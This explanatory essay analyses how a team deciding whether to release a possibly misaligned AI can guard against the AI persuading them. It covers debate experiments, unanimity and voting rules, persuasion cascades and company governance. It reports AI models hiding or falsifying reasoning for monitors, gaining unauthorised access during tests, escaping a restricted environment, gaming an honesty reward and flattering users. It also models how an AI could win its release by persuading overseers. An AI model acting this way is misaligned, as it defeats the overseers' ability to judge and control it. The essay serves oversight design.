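People seem to judge better with two opposed advisers than with one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, to about 70%, while a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, reduced it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics with 507 people, about half of whom were recruited because they started with a mistaken belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to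 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain. If the ten hear only their own AI's case, they are in the same position as the people who had a single adviser.

But 57.6% is not far above chance. If a judge is right that often whether the AI is safe or unsafe, a verdict of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and would raise the team's estimate that the AI is safe from 30% to 37%. At the 70% accuracy of the COVID-19 study, the estimate would rise to about 50%. Carro and colleagues' debaters had only three turns of 100 words each, and a team with a month might do considerably better.

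It might also face more skilful debaters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AIs argue over which suspect was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. Neither side could invent facts, but in some debates one side used rhetorical tricks such as jargon, padding or subtly faulty logic. Across 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debate may be less distorted. A debater that had trained for years to win over human judges could distort verdicts more than these tricks did.

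Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI that the team trusts is not clearly an improvement. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, describes how debate might support an argument that an AI is safe, and what else would have to be true for that argument to hold. One difficulty, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also mentions, is obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that the opposing AI can't find an error even if there is one.

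The debaters may also care about the outcome of a debate about release. In these experiments, researchers assigned the sides, and the AIs had no stake in which suspect the judge blamed. If the ten set two copies of their AI against each other and both copies want to be free, the one arguing against release has a reason to lose. The team could question them separately and threaten to shut both down if their answers differ. Wolitzky describes a similar scheme, in which honest answers are a stable outcome. But two copies of the same AI might easily come up with the same lie.

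*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a condition under which rival advisers serve a person as well as a perfectly aligned one would. Roughly, the person's interests must be a weighted average of the advisers' interests, as when one adviser is too eager for release and another too cautious. Adding copies of the AI with the same aims doesn't help the team, because their average is still those aims. The team needs an opponent with different aims, but that opponent will be weaker than the team's AI if no other system of its kind exists. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides of every debate, so their results don't show how often a stronger debater would win with the worse case.

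## Does requiring everyone to agree prevent a wrong release?

Ten gatekeepers can catch mistakes that one would miss, and requiring them all to agree helps a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose only five people have a say and their AI is misaligned. Each has studied the system separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release.

If any one of the five can release the AI alone, it stays contained only when all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of a wrong release is 41%. If all five must agree, a wrong release happens only when all five are mistaken, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

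### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful acts happen too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is positive. If the harm is as large as a typical error, one person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%.

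One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A person who knows about the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it. Before acting, they can consider what it would mean if their estimate were the most favourable of all, and require a wider margin of expected benefit when more people could have acted. For this reason, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon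 Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. These arguments are good reasons not to require everyone's consent for every bold act, but they only weakly support letting one gatekeeper release an AI, since the team might be unable to take it back, just as Australia could not get rid of its rabbits.

A unanimity rule inside one team does not stop another team from wrongly releasing its own AI. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing such an AI, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them did.

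### The price of a veto

Giving everyone a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic person now decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which a release requires unanimity. Hel, who ruled the underworld, agreed to free the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

Suppose the AI is safe, and each of the five gatekeepers independently recognises this 80% of the time. All five recognise it only 33% of the time, so the team keeps a safe AI contained about two times out of three. With ten gatekeepers, all of them recognise it only 11% of the time.

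The loss is smaller if they can vote again. If the five judged afresh every month, a safe AI would have a 91% chance of release within six months. But people who had doubts in March will often still have them in April, so release would take longer. Still, as we saw earlier, a delay of some months usually does little harm compared with a wrong release. If the chance of a wrong release really were 1 in 100,000, unanimity would be well worth the delay.

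### One cause acting on everyone

That figure depends on the five making their mistakes independently, but a real team has many reasons to make the same ones. Its members talk to the same AI, rely on the same tests and work for the same employer. They also chose to join the team, and engineers who thought this AI too dangerous to build probably never joined, or left. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among the people able to carry out a project may be skewed in a similar way, because those who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means.

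Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI finds a case for release that persuades every gatekeeper. The rest of the time, the gatekeepers judge independently as before. A single gatekeeper wrongly releases a misaligned AI with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. Five gatekeepers who must all agree do so with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or just over 5%.

Requiring unanimity removes about two-thirds of the risk, but a wrong release is still 5,000 times as likely as the independent calculation suggested. Adding members would not lower the risk further. Fifty gatekeepers would still approve a wrong release 5% of the time, and they would almost never all recognise a safe AI.

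Persuasion would be much less dangerous if the AI had to persuade each person separately. If it had an independent 5% chance of persuading each of the five, each would err 14.5% of the time, and all five would err together only about once in 16,000 cases. The first persuader is so dangerous because one success persuades the whole team. A faulty safety test that everyone trusts would do the same damage without any persuasion.

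The team can lower the floor by shielding a gatekeeper from the AI's persuasion. Suppose one of the five never talks to the AI or reads its arguments, votes before hearing from the other four, and relies only on tests that neither they nor the AI selected. Even when the AI has persuaded the other four, the fifth still has only a 10% chance of being wrong, so the risk of a wrong release falls from 5% to 0.5%. A second such gatekeeper would reduce it to about 0.05%.

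Repeated votes are also more dangerous when the AI is trying to persuade the team. If it had an independent 5% chance of persuading everyone each month, it would have a 46% chance of succeeding within a year. The team could reduce this risk by voting again only when there is new evidence, not just a new argument from the AI.

### When agreement is a warning

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how a small chance of shared error changes how much weight agreement deserves. In its example of police line-ups, each witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and then 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not.

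If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, the highest it gets. It then falls as more witnesses agree, to about 59% with ten. Ten witnesses would rarely all agree in a fair line-up, even about a guilty person, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased.

The same reasoning limits how much the ten gatekeepers can learn from a unanimous vote. If something persuades all of them to release a misaligned AI 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous yes cannot exceed 20, because a safe AI can persuade them all at most 100% of the time. If they started with a 30% chance that the AI was safe, their agreement could raise it to at most 90%. To reach 99%, they would need to cut that 5% risk of shared error to below about 0.4%.

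A split vote can be more reassuring. Take the five gatekeepers again, and suppose the AI is equally likely to persuade all of them at once whether or not it is safe. Starting from the same 30%, here is how probable it is that the AI is safe after each vote:

| Vote for release | Probability that the AI is safe |
|---|---:|
| 5 to 0 | 76% |
| 4 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 92% |

The dissenter is probably mistaken about the AI, but the dissent shows that the AI has not persuaded everyone. This assumes that the AI persuades either all five members or none. If its persuasion left exactly one holdout half the time, the chance that the AI is safe to release would be 85% after a 5 to 0 vote and 87% after a 4 to 1 vote, so the team would learn almost nothing from the dissent.

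The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, tried most capital cases before 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. According to the Talmud, this was because the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding something new for the defence. Gunn and colleagues show that the rule has a sound statistical basis if trials are occasionally biased.

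Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* interprets the rule that a unanimous vote to convict acquits the defendant as a defence against rulers who capture a court. A ruler who controls the judges can easily make them all agree, so unanimity becomes a sign of control. To get a conviction, the ruler would have to stage a dissent, which was difficult because scribes recorded the judges' reasons and others could examine them. *Informative Jury Disagreement* (2026) makes a similar argument about herding, in which jurors follow one another. Beyond some point, further votes to convict add almost no evidence of guilt, whereas a dissent shows that the jurors were not herding and can make the other votes more convincing.

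A team guarding an AI shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule exactly. Gatekeepers whom an AI has persuaded sincerely want to release it, unlike judges who are following a ruler's orders. If five yes votes meant refusal, one of the gatekeepers would vote no to get the AI out, and could write down good reasons for that vote. The Talmud's explanation suggests that the team could instead treat quick and complete agreement as a reason to wait and to bring in people who have not heard the AI's case. Waiting would help even without outsiders, because some of the AI's influence may fade.

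### Voting yes because everyone else might

Gatekeepers may also consider how their own vote could affect the outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this can make unanimous juries less reliable than they seem.

Suppose one of the five gatekeepers runs tests that go badly, and she lowers her estimate of the chance that the AI is safe from 30% to about 9%. Under a unanimity rule, her vote matters only if the other four vote yes, because any other no vote already keeps the AI contained. But if all four vote yes, each on independent evidence, the AI is 99.7% likely to be safe, so she should vote yes despite her own results.

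If everyone reasoned like this, everyone would vote yes and the votes would carry no information. In the stable outcome, each doubter votes yes some of the time. Suppose the five vote without talking first and all want to release the AI only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. Doubters then vote yes about 19% of the time, and the chance of a wrong release rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 700. With ten gatekeepers, doubters vote yes about half the time and the chance rises further, to about 1 in 460. Adding gatekeepers makes a wrong release more likely here, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that the same can happen with juries.

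People do vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* gave groups of three or six participants a jury-like decision. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well, but not the groups' decisions.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* answers the theory by noting that the simple models leave out jurors' ability to talk before they vote and the possibility that a divided jury ends in a mistrial. Both apply to the ten. A gatekeeper with bad test results can tell the others, who want to avoid a disaster as much as she does. If the team can't agree, it can run more tests and vote again.

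The theory also assumes that the other gatekeepers' votes are independent evidence, which is doubtful if they have all been talking to the same AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has persuaded the other four but not the fifth gatekeeper. Their yes votes then raise her estimate that release is right from 9% to only about 45%, so she should vote no. Gatekeepers are therefore most tempted to defer when their team overlooks the possibility that the others have all made the same mistake.

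### How to persuade a group

An AI, or a manager eager to launch, may not need to persuade everyone directly. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies how the sponsor of a proposal can win over a committee. The sponsor chooses a key member whose approval will sway others and gives that member the evidence. Approval then spreads through the committee in a "persuasion cascade".

The working paper *Consensus building* (2007) analyses a committee of two. Suppose Ana and Ben must both agree, and each will approve a proposal without studying it only if they are at least 90% confident that it will turn out well for them. Ana starts at 75% and Ben at 70%, and there is a 68% chance that it will turn out well for both. The proposal's sponsor gives the full report only to Ana. If she studies it and approves, Ben can work out that the chance it will turn out well for him has risen to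 0.68 / 0.75, or about 91%, so he approves without reading the report. The proposal passes 75% of the time, compared with 68% if both had studied the report.

Ben has reasoned correctly and saved himself some work, but the proposal now has two approvals and only one person has checked it. In the model, a member who studies the report learns the truth, but an AI might mislead a real gatekeeper. If it misleads the one who knows most about AI safety, and the other nine defer to that person, they will repeat the mistake.

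Two more of the paper's results are discouraging for a team like this one. A committee that must agree unanimously is easier to persuade when a proposal that benefits one member probably benefits the others too. This fits the gatekeepers well, because a bad release would probably hurt all of them. Adding members with a veto can also help the sponsor. A sceptic deciding alone would block the proposal without opening the report, but she may agree once a colleague she trusts has studied the report and approved.

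The sponsor may also gain by leaving each member unsure whether the others have already agreed. An AI could do this only if it could talk to the gatekeepers privately, as in Yudkowsky's committee version of the AI-box game. The team can prevent this by letting every member read every conversation, though a persuasive argument would then reach everyone.

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) gives a more encouraging result. Its persuader needs every member's vote and, like the prosecutor in the previous section, designs the tests but must report the results truthfully. When each member's evidence concerns only how the proposal would affect that member, the persuader does best by treating members differently. Some become rubber-stampers who approve without evidence of their own, some get partial information, and the most demanding get high-quality information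 because they would not approve with less.

One strict gatekeeper can therefore protect a team from this kind of persuader. Suppose all ten members see the same test, nine would release the AI at 50% confidence, and one insists on 90%. Under majority rule, the persuader can ignore the strict member and run the soft test from the previous section. Under unanimity, the persuader has to satisfy the strict member too, which cuts the number of misaligned AIs approved from 30 in 100 to about three.

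This benefit again depends on truthful test results. An AI that can deceive the strictest gatekeeper needs no better evidence for the others.

### Talking it over

Requiring unanimity also puts social pressure on the last person who disagrees. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants repeated the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people working alone almost never made the mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, participants repeated the wrong one only about a quarter as often. Conformity also fell sharply when participants wrote their answers privately.

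Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves. A gatekeeper facing nine colleagues has a much harder question to answer and more reason to think they know something the gatekeeper doesn't, so the pressure to agree could be stronger. It could also be weaker, because far more depends on the answer and the gatekeeper's job is to object.

Research on juries suggests that holdouts usually give way. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel studied American juries in the 1960s and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won about 90% of the time. Some of the minority were no doubt persuaded by good arguments. But the final vote is a poor measure of how many people reached the same view independently, so the ten people deciding on the release should record their votes before the discussion begins.

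Discussion can also fail to bring out what the group knows. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member has some facts that everyone shares and some that nobody else has, and the group must combine them to find the best answer. Groups tend to talk about the shared facts. A 2012 review of 65 such studies found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Similarly, a gatekeeper might notice something odd in a log but never mention it because nobody else brings it up. Requiring unanimity does not guarantee a fuller discussion. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that the unanimity rule seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

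An AI that takes part in the discussion can help a group to agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported testing the "Habermas Machine", an AI that drafted statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. The AI looked for common ground and took no side, so the experiments didn't test how well an AI could steer a group towards its own release. But the ten still have a reason to write their own summaries, because if the AI summarises their discussion, some of their agreement may come from its choice of words.

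### Majority rule, secret ballots and a single veto

The team could adopt other rules. The table uses the same five people, each with a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a misaligned AI and an 80% chance of recognising a safe one. The middle column includes the 5% chance that the AI persuades everyone it can reach, and the last column leaves persuasion out.

| Who must agree | Wrong release, independent errors | Wrong release, with persuader | Safe AI released |
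|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one of five | 41% | 44% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 94% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 5.0% | 74% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 33% |
| Three of four, plus a veto holder the AI can't reach | 0.04% | 0.5% | 66% |

Majority rule works well if errors are independent. Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century that a majority of independent judges, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, deciding by majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value of the act. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg points out that if jurors are competent and judge independently, it makes little sense to let a minority overrule the majority. If they form their judgments together, requiring a larger majority may be preferable because it ensures general agreement.

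If the AI may persuade everyone, moving from a majority to unanimity reduces wrong releases only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and it cuts the chance of releasing a safe AI from 94% to 33%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to unanimity, because an AI may persuade most people without persuading everyone. If it could persuade any four of the five people but never the fifth, majority rule would allow a wrong release whenever it did so, while unanimity would usually prevent one. Unanimity also protects better against the other kind of capture that Dewan describes, in which a ruler fills most of the seats with supporters and lets the rest dissent. A company that wanted to launch would need to appoint only three enthusiasts under majority rule, but five under unanimity.

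Secret ballots protect a doubter from colleagues and managers, and make it harder for the AI to find out whom it still has to persuade. They also interrupt persuasion cascades, because members can't see and follow each other's votes. But under a unanimity rule, a secret no can block release without explanation, so the team can't correct a mistaken doubt or investigate a good one. The ten could get most of the benefits of both secrecy and explanation by voting secretly before any discussion and submitting written reasons with their votes. If they prefer to vote openly, they could follow the Sanhedrin and have the most junior members vote first, so that their seniors' votes don't sway them.

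Under the rule in the last row of the table, only one person, whom the AI can't reach, has a veto, and release also requires the agreement of three of the other four. This rule has the same 0.5% risk as a unanimous team with one isolated member, but releases a safe AI twice as often. However, it depends heavily on one person. The company could replace a stubborn veto holder, or a persuaded colleague could pass on the AI's arguments. If the AI had a way to persuade the veto holder along with the others, the risk would return to about 5%.

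## How do real teams decide, and do they agree?

None of the three leading American AI companies has published a rule that everyone on a team must agree before the company releases a model. Anthropic and OpenAI leave the decision to one or two executives, and Google doesn't name the people who make it. Other staff can advise, object or resign.

### Who recommends, who approves and who can block

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify the risk. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. They normally decide before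 telling the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its mission.

Of the three, this comes closest to the ten gatekeepers' rule, because both executives apparently have to approve, though Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. With the error rates from the previous section, two independent judges would both wrongly favour a misaligned AI 1% of the time. If the AI also had a 5% chance of persuading everyone, the figure would be about 6%. The two executives read the same report and work for the same company, so they could easily make the same mistake even if the AI didn't persuade them.

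Anthropic requires wider consent, from both its board and the Trust, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' AIs pose similar dangers anyway. A stricter rule makes sense here because this argument is the most likely to make a careful team rush.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may decide without its advice. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion. Unlike the advisers, the board can block a release, because it can reverse the decision.

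These rules were still in use in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to them. OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any model reached "Critical", its highest level of dangerous capability. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting them as a model called Astra approached Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

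Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific. It allows the company to deploy a dangerous model once the company judges that precautions have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't identify who approves the result. ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, reports that a corporate governance body must approve the safety argument before general release. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and notes that much depends on the company's own judgment.

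| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Whose refusal is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently either of them; also the board and the Trust if the case depends on rivals |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The person deciding; the board, by reversing the decision |
| Google | Internal reviewers | A governance body it doesn't name | Not disclosed |

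People with the formal power to refuse a release may be forced to back down if they use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that tried to stop a release most of the staff wanted might face the same threat, although this dispute was not about releasing a particular model.

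The companies have also given little attention to the possibility that an AI might persuade the people who apply these rules. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. In its 2026 legal framework, it calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after a launch may work better than testing beforehand. Google has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, but it covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others.

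Anthropic comes closest to addressing the ten's problem. It warns that AI systems inside a company might manipulate the evidence people use to assess the systems' safety. By the time AI can do the work of a company's researchers, it may also be producing much of the safety analysis. Anthropic recommends that developers at that point apply very high standards of evidence and consider carefully whether an AI has tampered with it. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

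### The disagreement of late 2026

Mills's Axios report of November 24 drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models to the public. In internal tests, researchers had found the models difficult or impossible to control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

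Her sources disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with the danger, and people who knew the models feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

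The report is good evidence that well-informed staff disagree, but it doesn't show how many are on each side. Two dozen people are a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. By July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that some of the company's senior leaders and many of its employees signed. Concern is evidently common, though someone can want the industry to slow down and still approve of their own company's next launch.

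Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". He had led the writing of the company's safety reports, so he knew its public case for each release unusually well. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

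Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, stayed. He put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade but judged that current models posed little risk. Someone with these views can approve each launch while fearing where the launches will lead. So a team might agree unanimously to release a model even if its members are deeply divided about the whole project.

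There is even a dispute about who remains at OpenAI to object. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The Axios report didn't prompt it either, because the company's spokesperson had already mentioned the delay to Mills.

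Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models to let its safety and security measures catch up. Staff can still use new models internally, though Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each one for research on making AI more capable.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks these steps are too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. They want AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe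 that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's delay shows a company can hold back to its own disadvantage, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence that staff objections can make a company do so, because we don't know how much they influenced Amodei. Under Anthropic's published rules, Amodei can stop a release by refusing, but an ordinary researcher who feels just as strongly can only try to convince him.

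### Why keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping the company's most powerful models for its own staff would not make those models safe, because its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". The incidents Anthropic described in August show why internal use can still be unsafe, so restricting models to staff is not an easy compromise for a divided company.

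In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that an outside evaluator's test environment had no internet connection, but it had been connected by mistake. Anthropic suspects that the models explained away signs that the systems were real. It also found them reckless because they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The harm came from testing the models, so a later decision not to launch them could not have prevented it.

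Problems can start even earlier, during training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise) for about a month. Staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. Some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

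Those reviewers were gatekeepers of a kind, and nothing suggests that an AI had argued with them. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person who must judge a long list of warnings, many of them mistaken, may start dismissing them without proper review.

The first decision to release a model may also be much smaller than a launch. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour safety review before it let more of its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. One early version escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. They conclude that companies should rely less on testing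 before deployment and more on staged access, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

The companies' rules partly reflect this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public launches. Google requires protections against misuse only before an external launch, but also requires protections against misaligned behaviour before high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research.

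Keeping a model internal removes some dangers. Criminals can't sign up to use it, and the company can respond faster if something goes wrong. Anthropic earns money from launches, so it has a reason to stress the limits of keeping a model internal. But internal use doesn't remove the danger that most worries the ten gatekeepers, because a company can let an AI act unsupervised without launching it.

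### When users like the model

In two decisions about GPT-4o, OpenAI gave weight to how much people liked the model. The first was to launch an update to the model in ChatGPT, starting on April 25, 2025. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial generally liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, and it went ahead with the launch.

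The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In an account published that May, the company admitted it had been wrong to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts. It thought that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. It also promised to block future launches over doubts like the testers', even when the numbers looked good.

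The testers had noticed something real but couldn't say exactly what it was, while the evidence on the other side was easy to measure. Under OpenAI's rules, they could only hope that somebody would listen. A gatekeeper could have a similarly vague doubt about an AI, but under a unanimity rule that person could refuse without first putting a number on it.

The second decision was to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025, after users protested at its removal. Altman admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on. He also said that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology. The reversal shows that a company may find it harder to withdraw a model than to launch one, even if the model runs entirely on the company's own servers. But OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure, so this isn't evidence that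 it would restore a model it considered dangerous.

Neither episode shows a model seeking its own release. There is no evidence that GPT-4o aimed to be launched or kept, and it did not argue its case to OpenAI's managers. Training had made the model pleasing to users, and the company took that into account. Similarly, if the ten let a hundred doctors consult their AI and the doctors loved it, the team would come under pressure to release it, even if the AI never mentioned release.

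### The vote before the Challenger launch

In January 1986, managers got an agreed recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger by narrowing the group they asked. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the disaster, reconstructed the decision in its report that June.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. The night before the launch, the company recommended on a conference call with NASA against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately.

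Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without giving the engineers a vote. Mason later testified that it was already clear the group would not be unanimous.

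The managers rejoined the call and gave NASA their new recommendation. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. It concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

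The burden of proof had also shifted. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews they had to show it was safe. Their data were too sparse to prove either. A team that would normally keep an AI contained until it had good evidence of safety could shift the burden in the same way without noticing, if its managers began asking doubters to show what was wrong.

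Leaving the engineers out of the vote was only part of the cause of the disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had gradually accepted damage to the O-rings as normal because shuttles kept returning safely. If she is right, the people at Thiokol shared this error long before that evening, and a wider vote might have delayed this launch without correcting the error.

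A unanimity rule would still have stopped the launch that night, but only if the engineers had been among the people who had to agree. Whoever chooses the gatekeepers can therefore get around the rule without persuading anyone. At OpenAI, the chief executive both chooses the safety advisers and decides whether to follow their advice.

### How a team comes to look unanimous

A company can also lose its doubters without anyone deciding to exclude them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of a company's 1,000 employees think its AI is too dangerous to release. Each year, a quarter of the doubters leave, along with 5% of everyone else. The company fills the vacancies with people who know its plans, 80% of whom favour release. After three years, doubters have fallen from 40% of staff to about 22%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared.

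In October 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. If many left, the companies might find their work harder and the public might take the danger more seriously. The people left to make release decisions would also agree with each other more. Someone who stays can still object to the next release, but by staying they may make the company's decisions look more widely supported than they are.

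A resignation gives outsiders better evidence of sincerity than a quiet objection does, because employees who quit may give up a high salary and valuable shares. But sincere employees can still be wrong. People may also leave for several reasons at once, and someone who is exhausted or has quarrelled with a manager may sincerely describe the problem as one of safety.

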